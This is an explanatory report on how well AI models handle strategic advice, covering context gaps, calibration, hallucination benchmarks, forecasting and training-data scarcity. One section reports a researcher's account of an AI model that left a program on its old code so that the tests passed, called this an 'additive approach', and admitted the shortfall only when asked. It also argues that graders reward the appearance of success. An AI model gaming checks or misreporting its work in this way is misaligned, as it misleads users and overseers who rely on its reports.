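Professional advice resembles strategy more than computing tasks do, because the right answer depends on the person asking. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied 15,555 real health conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Another AI model rated the safety of the answers twice, first on their own and then with what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About one in four conversations rated safe in isolation were rated unsafe with that added context. Fitness advice changed the most, moving from among the safest categories to among the riskiest once the ratings took users' medical conditions into account.

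In most of the harmful cases, the user had already disclosed the decisive fact, sometimes several conversations earlier. This is good evidence that memory could close part of the gap, provided the model connects an ulcer mentioned in March with a question about fasting in June. The ratings measure risk, not actual injuries, and no clinician checked them.

Giving a model more context helps less than one might expect. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had professionals invent clients with different degrees of vulnerability, and rated health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the most vulnerable clients, the same answers scored 5 out of 7 when the rating model had no information about the client and 3 out of 7 when it did. Adding up to five facts about the client to the question did not fully close this gap, whether the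 facts were those people said they would be most likely to mention or those professionals considered most relevant.

In law, *LexPilot* (2026) tested whether models can ask a useful question when told to, using Chinese civil disputes described by laypeople. Each model had up to two rounds. The best model, Claude Opus 5, asked no relevant and answerable question in about a quarter of the consultations. The instructions required a question, so a habit of answering straight away can't explain these failures.

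### Doesn't a human consultant lack the same facts?

A consultant who arrives at the pharmacy firm on Monday knows no more about it than the model does. If both would recommend the hospital contract based on the owner's two-hundred-word description, the fault lies in the description, and it seems unfair to blame the model. This is a sound defence of the model's reasoning and a good reason not to compare a model's first answer with a consultant's final report.

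But the consultant keeps learning after Monday morning. By Friday they have interviewed the engineers, heard about the hospital group's hiring habits, and watched the chief engineer stare out of the window in a meeting while the owner talked about the contract. They may have signed a confidentiality agreement and learned of the offer for the firm. If they stay for six months, they can also change the plan in response to things that nobody knew at the start.

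A good consultant also questions the client's account of the problem. In *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise the real problem in a piece of office work, models consistently took people's stated positions at face value. In one case, an acquisition offer came with a 48-hour deadline meant to stop the seller from looking for a better price, but models treated the deadline as a matter of logistics. In another, a finance chief wanted an "objective analysis" but had already ordered a 15% cost cut. Instructions may help. *DLawBench* (2026), in which models interview a simulated legal client, tells them to treat the client's account as the client's belief rather than as fact, and to watch for omissions.

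A language model could in principle interview people or stay with a firm for months, and developers have begun to test the interviewing. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) puts models through consulting case interviews and judges them partly on whether they request the right data. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), a simulated customer answers questions about a vague business request. The consultant's large advantage today may therefore not be permanent.

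### What company records add

Agents that can search a firm's files already find some missing facts without asking anyone. How many they find depends heavily on how easy the right source is to recognise. In the software-tool tasks of *LHAW*, agents that lacked background knowledge, such as which team a request referred to, still succeeded 75% to 92% of the time without asking, though this result rests on only about a dozen tasks. When the missing detail was which file or system to use, they succeeded 35% to 49% of the time.

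*AM-Bench* planted misleading alternatives among the agents' tools and sources, like those that tend to end up on a real company's shared drive by accident. Agents with missing or ambiguous context used about 60% more text than usual, probably because they were searching through candidate sources, and succeeded in only 19% to 28% of runs. In a consulting task from *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), the headline benchmark for handling a call is 5.5 minutes, but an appendix corrects it to 6.2. An agent that misses the correction will overstate how far the call centre lags behind the benchmark.

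Access to documents can make a model less likely to ask questions. When Su and Cardie gave their models relevant passages from Wikipedia, average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Su and Cardie think the passages made the questions look answerable. The founder's model might likewise find ten years of punctual payments in the accounts and become more confident that the customer will stay, when no file records the unreturned calls.

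All of these tests concern routine work, so they give only a rough idea of how much records would improve strategic advice. Relying on them also means assuming that a model will use a fact properly once it has it, which is doubtful. Stuff's *Ever used or thought of using artificial intelligence (AI) for financial advice?* describes a test in which researchers told three chatbots exactly how each client was vulnerable, for instance, that a pregnant woman's partner didn't share money. The chatbots did not respond appropriately, and some of their advice could have made matters worse.

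Professionals and models can also disagree when they have the same facts. In King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk*, 190 financial advisers and nine models chose portfolios for the same ten fictional clients. Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the professionals, which could cost a client up to £42,000 per £100,000 over twenty years with little reduction in long-term volatility. The researchers also found faults in the human advice, so the professionals' choices aren't a perfect standard. Still, missing client facts can't explain the difference. Missing information also doesn't easily explain why company details shifted the advice by only 11% on average in the trendslop experiment, or why models in games make poor use of what they have already observed.

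## Do models know when their judgement is unreliable?

An adviser who lacks a decisive fact can still be useful if they know how unsure to be. Calibration is the match between a speaker's stated confidence and how often they are right. Suppose two forecasters each make 100 yes-or-no predictions and get 60 right. One claims to be 90% sure every time, and the other claims 60%. They are equally accurate, but the first is badly overconfident and the second is perfectly calibrated.

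The Brier score puts a number on the difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who says 90% and the one who says 60% score, respectively,

$$0.6(1-0.9)^2+0.4(0-0.9)^2=0.33$$

$$0.6(1-0.6)^2+0.4(0-0.6)^2=0.24$$

Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, so the overconfident forecaster does worse than someone who knows nothing and admits it. In general, a forecaster who says $q$ and is right with frequency $p$ can expect a score of

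$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ is the penalty for miscalibration, which is 0.09 for the forecaster who says 90%. The term $p(1-p)$ is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecaster is well calibrated, and only better information reduces it. A good Brier score therefore requires knowledge as well as calibration. Someone who gives the annual average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but their forecast doesn't help people decide whether to take an umbrella because it is the same every day.

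Overconfidence can reverse a recommendation, just as a missing fact can. For the founder who depends on one large customer, expanding is worthwhile only if the customer has more than a two-thirds chance of staying. An adviser who puts that chance at 90% when the evidence supports 60% will wrongly recommend expanding. This overconfidence takes time to detect, because an adviser who is right 60% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four out of five decisions right.

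### Why training can reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly at OpenAI, argues that developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing. (A "hallucination" is a plausible falsehood produced by a model.) The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

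Some errors of this kind start in the first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Many facts about small private firms probably also follow no pattern and rarely appear in the training text.

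Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, a guess scores $p$ on average and a blank scores 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Such scoring also gives no credit for a clarifying question, which may help explain why models rarely ask for missing facts.

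Now suppose a wrong answer costs $k$ points. A guess earns $p-k(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if $p>k/(1+k)$. Setting the penalty at

$$k=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

makes guessing worthwhile only when confidence exceeds $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip) and 9 points for 90%. The founder's decision has the same structure. Expanding loses 20 or gains 10, so a mistake costs twice what a success earns, and the threshold is two thirds. A test with no penalty rewards a model as if the founder's loss were zero.

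Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the instructions of mainstream tests, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. They doubt that separate hallucination tests will help much while the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards still reward guessing.

The paper makes a theoretical argument, backed by a survey of benchmarks, but doesn't compare models trained under the two kinds of scoring. Its framework also leaves out missing context. If a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobiles, the answer doesn't count as an error, because nothing in the prompt shows what the user meant.

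### How often do models guess?

The testing firm Artificial Analysis has built a benchmark that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in six fields that include business and law. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the first 40 models tested gave more right answers than wrong ones.

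Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. A rate of 50% means that when the model didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time.

In autumn 2026, models differed widely in how often they guessed when they could not answer a question correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their "max" effort setting and the Google models at "high".

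Leading models differ so much in how often they guess that developers can evidently reduce guessing, though doing so may also mean fewer right answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that when Argon appeared in September, its accuracy on an older version of the test was 50%, five points below that of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 13 points below GPT-6 Astra's. A month later, Carbon's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than Argon's, and it guessed more often. How often a model guesses also depends on its settings, and Carbon's rate is only 4% at medium effort.

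The hallucination rate measures how readily a model guesses, which isn't quite the same as calibration. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, declines ten, and is 90% sure of each of its other answers. If it is perfectly calibrated, it gets 81 right and 9 wrong. Its hallucination rate is then 47%, because it answered 9 of the 19 questions it didn't get right and declined the rest. A model that knows a lot declines few questions, so a few wrong answers can push the rate up even if it is well calibrated.

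Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the benchmark's highest accuracy, 79%, and its highest net score, 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer. The table below gives approximate results per 100 questions, based on the published figures, with small mismatches from rounding. The last column shows what the score would be if each error lost nine points, the penalty that corresponds to a 90% threshold.

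| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Score if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 48 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 30 |

Fable scores best of the four models when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, and Argon scores best when the penalty for a wrong answer is very large. The calculation assumes the models would behave the same under both rules. A model told about the nine-point penalty might decline to answer more often, and Kalai and colleagues want tests to measure that adjustment.

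These questions all test recall, because each has an answer in some academic or industry source. A model could decline to name a company's founding year and still express far too much confidence that the company should enter a new market.

### How well do models forecast?

Forecasting is closer to strategy, because the outcome hasn't happened yet when the model gives its probability. The usual human benchmark is superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

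Models still forecast less accurately than superforecasters in 2025. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best ones scored better than the general crowd but significantly worse than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

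The institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test with two kinds of question. "Dataset" questions come automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms and require more judgement because they often concern one-off events. In the spring of 2026, superforecasters were still well ahead of the best AI on market questions, with Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059 respectively, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

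By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

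Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, disputes the claim. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare new systems with that old baseline. The institute acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable over time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Superforecasters surveyed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* add that if enough systems enter, one will eventually pass the baseline by luck, and that many questions about weather, sport and finance reward access to data more than judgement.

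Live tournaments avoid the problem of the old baseline, because people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

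In 2025, de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, when he was working with an AI forecasting company, he judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that they were close. AI agents then held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup.

This evidence suggests that models are not severely overconfident about the future. The Brier score penalizes false certainty heavily, and no system could match superforecasters on it while regularly assigning a 90% probability to things that happen 60% of the time. But the score doesn't measure calibration alone, so a system that has read more data than any person could be somewhat more overconfident than a superforecaster and still get the same score.

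The pharmacy owner is also unlikely to use the top systems, most of which are specialised products with their own search and forecasting software. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind, and expected them to match top human forecasters by the end of the year.

### Why forecasting an event is easier than choosing an action

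A tournament gives the forecaster a question, a deadline and a rule for settling the answer. "Will the hospital group renew its contract by June 2029?" would be a fair tournament question. The owner has to come up with that question, which means noticing that renewal matters more than, say, the price per hospital. They also have to think of the options, including ones nobody has offered, such as a short paid pilot. Even perfect probabilities wouldn't settle the choice, because the owner must still decide how much risk of bankruptcy is acceptable.

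Choosing also requires forecasts of what would happen under each option, which forecasters call conditional forecasts. A firm deciding whether to sign, for example, would estimate how likely it is to be profitable in three years if it signs and how likely if it declines. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. The institute is preparing a new test.

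Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead, because a decision depends on what the action would cause. Suppose software firms with hospital contracts usually do well because hospitals choose firms that are already strong. A forecast that firms with these contracts tend to prosper would be accurate, but signing one would do little for a weak firm.

An AI forecaster might get around this by estimating the result for every combination of the relevant circumstances, such as the firm's strength, market conditions and the number of rivals, and then estimating each again with only the decision changed. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but easy for a machine. Alexander says that at least one company tries something similar, and that there are no studies yet of how well it works.

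Testing causal forecasts is difficult because nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch the result. A game is simpler than an economy, but it could show how much less accurate a model's causal forecasts are than its plain ones.

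### Long-range and open-ended questions

There is little direct evidence on whether models become more overconfident the further ahead they forecast. A system can join ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submission, so its first scores reflect only questions that settled within weeks. Nobody will be able to score this year's models on three-year forecasts until 2029, by which time developers will have replaced them several times.

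Forecasts of AI progress give some reason for concern. They often look far ahead, and the past is a poor guide to them. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the pace every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of hard mathematical questions, before the end of the year. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest miscalibration, though this one surprise proves nothing by itself, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. If the field is special, which some experts dispute, skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to the unprecedented ones that strategists face, and people seem to have the same weakness.

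Open-ended advice has a further problem, which is simple arithmetic. A business plan might rest on ten assumptions about customers, costs, hiring and so on. If each is 95% likely and they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

An adviser could therefore be perfectly calibrated about each sentence and still leave the owner far too confident in the plan as a whole. A good plan survives the failure of some assumptions, so uncertainty compounds most in plans where every step depends on the one before.

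Tests of open-ended answers don't necessarily correct this. Of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench, in which another model grades the answers against a rubric, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under that rubric, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

Human ratings may add to the effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey of why large models fail, notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model. A rater shown two replies to the pharmacy owner might well prefer "Sign the contract, and here is how" to "It depends on whether the hospital group poaches its suppliers' staff". A tendency to agree with users could have the same effect when the owner has already hinted at an answer. *KWBench* found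 that models took people's stated positions at face value, but this does not show whether agreement makes a model more certain, or by how much.

### What reduces overconfidence?

Developers can change the reward used in training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer, and combine the usual reward for being right with one based on the Brier score. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward can be written

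$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The two forecasters from the start are both right 60% of the time, so under the usual reward they both earn 0.6 on average. Under this reward, the one who says 90% earns 0.27 on average and the one who says 60% earns 0.36.

A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of zero is perfectly calibrated, but it earns a reward of 0. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the best confidence to state is $p$, and the average reward is then $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and honestly stating that probability. The method still depends on finding out whether each answer was right, so for the hospital contract it would have to wait years for $c$.

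Combining several forecasts can help too, if the forecasters are good. In the Metaculus tournament, the team of the ten best bots finished almost level with the professionals. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind.

A founder who can't retrain the model can still ask it for a probability and compare that with the break-even point. The probability often doesn't need to be exact. If the model's estimate is 90% but one piece of bad news could plausibly lower it to 60%, the range includes the founder's break-even point of two thirds, so it is worth calling the customer before spending any money.

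Another simple check is to ask the same question several times in separate conversations. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which inconsistent answers to related questions helped to reveal hallucinations. Three different birthdays for one person, for example, are an obvious warning. The check works less well on strategy. In the trendslop experiment, models chose differentiation almost every time, so an owner who asked ten times would probably have got the same answer each time, whether or not it suited the firm.

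## Is there too little training data for long-term planning?

Slow results make it hard to train a model to express confidence that matches its accuracy. According to the data-scarcity argument, strategic judgement as a whole is also hard to train, because the written record of past decisions is poor training material, results arrive too slowly for practice to replace it, and each result is weak evidence about the quality of the decision behind it.

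### What the written record leaves out

Nobody can observe how a rejected option would have turned out. If the pharmacy owner signs the hospital contract, for example, there will be no record of how the firm would have done without it. Failures also tend to be written about less than successes. The story of a bankrupt software firm seldom becomes a case study, while a successful firm may get a magazine profile in which the founder, years later, remembers the decision as bolder and better reasoned than it was. A model trained on such accounts learns successful people's beliefs about why they succeeded, which may be inaccurate.

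A firm's own data can have similar gaps. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) simulates a food wholesaler whose records show what shoppers bought but not what they wanted and couldn't find. A buyer who orders too little broccoli then sees low broccoli sales, which look like a reason to order even less.

More records of the same kind may not help. Suppose 100 firms receive the hospital group's offer. The 50 with an enthusiastic chief engineer sign, the other 50 decline, all 100 survive, and no record mentions the engineers. Perhaps the signers would have gone bankrupt without the contract, and the others would have survived either way. Signing then raises the average chance of survival from 50% to 100%. Or perhaps the firms that declined would have gone bankrupt if they had signed, and the signers would have survived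 either way. Signing then lowers it from 100% to 50%. The records are identical in both cases. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) uses an example with this structure to prove that a text history, an action and an outcome can be too little to show even whether the action helped or hurt.

The example is extreme, and real records usually contain some of the relevant circumstances. But it means a developer can't be sure that collecting ten times as many case studies would fix the problem.

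### How many outcomes would it take?

Reinforcement learning could in principle let a model learn planning from practice instead of from written records, but it needs many graded attempts, and a five-year plan produces only one grade, after five years. That grade is also noisy, because a plan's success depends on more than its quality.

Suppose one strategy succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%. The standard formula for the number of outcomes needed per strategy to tell them apart is

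$$n=\frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% "power"). These choices set $z_1=1.96$ and $z_2=0.84$, so

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.2475+0.25)}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}560$$

A fair comparison would therefore need more than 3,100 similar firms, each following a randomly assigned strategy for five years. By contrast, a unit test grades code in seconds, with almost no noise. At one second per test, a model could receive 3,120 grades in 52 minutes, and for most code one grade would be enough.

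The number of outcomes needed falls quickly as the difference between strategies grows. Telling a strategy that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time takes only about 36 outcomes each, so a modest record could teach a model to avoid serious blunders. Training can also combine weak evidence from thousands of different decisions, without settling each comparison separately, and teach a model a habit that helps a little in all of them, such as checking whether a firm depends on one customer. The 1,560 figure shows how little one outcome reveals, but a model can still learn something from fewer outcomes than that.

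Noise can still harm training. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that a model has about a 50% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right even if its reasoning is wrong. When it does, training reinforces the bad reasoning.

### Which decision deserves the credit?

Over five years, the owner will make hundreds of decisions about prices, hiring and product features. If the firm fails, the owner has to work out which decisions caused the failure. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

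Common training methods give every step in an attempt the same credit. As Zhang notes, this means that when an attempt fails, one wrong action on the third turn receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. Repetition makes up for this, because good steps turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. But the signal gets weaker as attempts get longer. If a result depends equally on 100 independent decisions, each accounts for only 1% of the variation in results. AI agents that repair software already face a mild form of this problem. In one set-up that Zhang cites, they averaged about 64 turns per task.

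Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to divide the credit more finely. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model summarizes its progress and cites turns as critical. The method then compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts at the same task and gives the important ones more weight. It outperformed the best rival methods on difficult search and research tasks.

Such comparisons need several attempts at the same task. For them to give an unbiased estimate of an action's effect, according to Zhang, the researcher must restore the exact situation that preceded the action, try an alternative, and apply the same rules to everything that follows. A researcher can do this in a computer game with a save button, but not with the hospital contract.

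### How little information each attempt provides

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, puts numbers on the cost of long attempts in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. When a model learns to predict text, every token (a word or fragment) gives it something to learn from, and Ord estimates this at about 3 bits per token for most of that training. A pass-or-fail grade for a whole attempt provides at most

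$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where $p$ is the chance of passing. This equals one bit when $p$ is 50%, and only 0.08 bits when $p$ is 1%. Very hard tasks are therefore especially uninformative, a point that Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, also makes.

An attempt at a hard mathematics problem may run to 10,000 tokens, which yields less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. Ord guesses that a software task that takes a person about an hour and a half uses a million tokens, which yields less than a millionth of a bit per token. Overall, he estimates that this kind of training provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of computing than learning from text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that generating an attempt also takes much more computing than processing existing text. For month-long projects,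 Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who says that learning one bit per month is a slow way to make progress.

Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn less. Many of the bits in ordinary text are worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, whereas knowing whether a plan worked is nearly always useful. Grading plans for partial success could also provide more than one bit.

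Ord's companion paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that developers need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more computing power when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data behind this estimate are thin, and that training has probably become more efficient since the early reasoning models Ord studied.

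Reinforcement learning has worked very well for mathematics and code despite these ceilings. Ord's best guess is that it produces deep skill in the areas that developers choose to train and little improvement elsewhere. He recalls that DeepMind, Google's AI company, had a program that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. If he is right, more training on code would do little to help the pharmacy owner. Time limits training on strategy more than computing does, because a company can buy more computers but still has to wait five years to see how a five-year plan turns out.

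### What do graders reward when no test exists?

A developer could have people or other models grade strategic advice as soon as a model gives it, instead of waiting to see how it turns out. But in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt suspects that grading on hard-to-check tasks teaches models to *appear* successful.

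Suppose, for example, that a strategy report needs a difficult section on how a rival will respond. If the model attempts the section, it writes a good one 40% of the time and an obviously bad one otherwise. If it leaves the section out and writes a confident summary, the grader notices 20% of the time. When a report scores one point for satisfying the grader and zero otherwise, an honest attempt averages 0.4 points and the omission averages 0.8, so training reinforces the omission.

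Greenblatt saw this kind of behaviour when using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, hard-to-check tasks. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different design. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It described this as an "additive approach". When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it replied that it had not. Having a second model review the work helped, but the reviewer sometimes accepted misleading write-ups.

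This evidence is mostly one person's experience with two models that Anthropic has since replaced, and Greenblatt calls the explanation a guess. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his own. But he thought it very likely to persist where experts often disagree and where checking the work is not much easier than doing it, which fairly describes the hospital contract. If it does persist there, training on graders' opinions could make strategic advice more persuasive without making it better.

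Jay Kruer draws a related conclusion from AI's success in mathematics. In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, he argued in September 2026 that pure mathematics is the best possible case for these systems because a theorem already specifies the task exactly. Mathematicians had spent decades examining the statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a proof-checking program can test whether a proof establishes it. Most work has no such specification, and writing one is expensive. Kruer says that chip-design projects typically have about three specification and validation engineers for every designer.

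The pharmacy firm's owner would find it hard to specify exactly what makes a decision good. "Maximise profit over three years" would favour a plan to stop fixing the pharmacies' software in year three. The owner could add rules about reputation, staff and debt, but each might have its own loopholes. Kruer also notes that specifications often change as people learn from doing the work, and the owner's idea of success may well change after the first hospital goes live.

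Kruer goes further and claims that models generalise well only to tasks close to those they trained on. The data-scarcity argument depends most on this claim, but the post includes no measurements to support it. If skills carry over from tasks with reliable grades, as Todd expects, models may not need many grades on strategy tasks.

### Is strategy a special case?

Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for decision analysis, doubts that there is too little training data for long-term planning. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Gooen writes that it is "unclear why" high-level strategic thinking should be harder to automate than software engineering, medical diagnosis or personalised teaching. Many respected analysts work from public information, and their advantage comes from investigating it carefully, which AI systems could imitate.

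Gooen's best reply to the data-scarcity argument is that coding isn't fully checkable either. No test measures whether code is elegant, well documented or easy to maintain, yet models have improved at all three. Gooen also suggests ways to grade strategic skill without waiting years to see how plans turn out. Developers could test whether a model predicts what particular experts would conclude after long deliberation, how well it forecasts, how well it plays strategy games such as *Civilization V*, and whether its arguments are consistent.

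The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because doctors see many patients with the same disease and often learn the true diagnosis within days. Each proposed grade also measures only part of good strategic judgement. A model that perfectly predicts the experts will repeat their mistakes, and a model that argues consistently can still start from a false premise.

Still, people face the same shortage. A consultant with a thirty-year career may see the results of a few dozen major decisions, far fewer than 1,560. Either people make up for this with general reasoning learned elsewhere, which models might also do, or human strategic expertise is less reliable than clients assume. Gooen concedes that people are probably better than models for now at work that is hard to check, but thinks models could beat them.

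### Practice on past events

Forecasting is the most direct way to avoid waiting for outcomes. A language model's training data ends at a cutoff date, so developers can ask it to predict later events whose results are already known and grade its answers immediately.

Chandak and colleagues used this to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. They had to filter the questions, because over 40% of those selected at one stage contained the answer, and training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse. After training on the filtered questions, a small model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) forecast about as well as much larger ones. It also became better calibrated on tests of general knowledge and science unrelated to forecasting.

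With a reward based only on the Brier score, like the one Damani and colleagues proposed, an unlikely guess that turns out to be correct earns very little, and the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding a point for a correct answer cut this to about 4%. A strategist also has to be willing to propose unlikely possibilities, so training that discourages guessing too strongly could suppress useful ideas.

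Other teams have had similar success. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic trained an open model on about 10,000 past questions and raised its score on a Metaculus test from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the leading general models in the comparison. Answering 50% to everything scores 0 on this test, and perfect foresight scores 100. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents on live events instead of past ones, and they improved in most subject areas after eight days.

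In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to addressing the problem of long horizons. They had a model forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates before the result, searching only news available by each date. Training improved its Brier score on new events from 0.731 to 0.626. On this version of the score, which covers questions with several possible answers, giving every answer equal odds scores 0.771. Most of the improvement came from judging the evidence better, and a smaller part came from finding better evidence. Training on several dates per event also worked better than training on one, and the advantage was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the result.

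These experiments are good evidence against the strongest form of the scarcity argument. The models learned something that worked on new questions, even though each event happened only once and the outcomes were noisy.

The skill didn't transfer everywhere, though. Chandak and colleagues found that training only on open-ended questions did not improve a model's answers to yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they added some of those to the training set. They left out long written forecasts, the usual form of strategic advice, because they did not know how to grade them. In *AlphaBet*, a version that kept notes between dates did slightly worse than one that started afresh each time. Ye and colleagues think this may be because the training gave the notes no credit for helping later forecasts, which is an example of the credit assignment problem.

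The method also can't provide practice over periods longer than the time since the model's training cutoff. A model whose knowledge ends in spring 2025 can practise on events of the following months, but the answers to its first five-year questions won't be known until 2030. Developers could instead train a model only on text from before 2015, but the training set would be smaller and older. Even then, past events don't show what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

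### Practice in games and simulated firms

Simulators can supply the missing alternatives, because a program can run the same situation many times. Games are the simplest simulators. In *SPIRAL* (2025), models played noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves, and improved by up to 10.5% on reasoning tests. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to invent 26 more games and expanded the collection into 336 variants. A small model's average score on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after it learned to imitate a larger model playing these games, and then to 64.9% after it played against itself.

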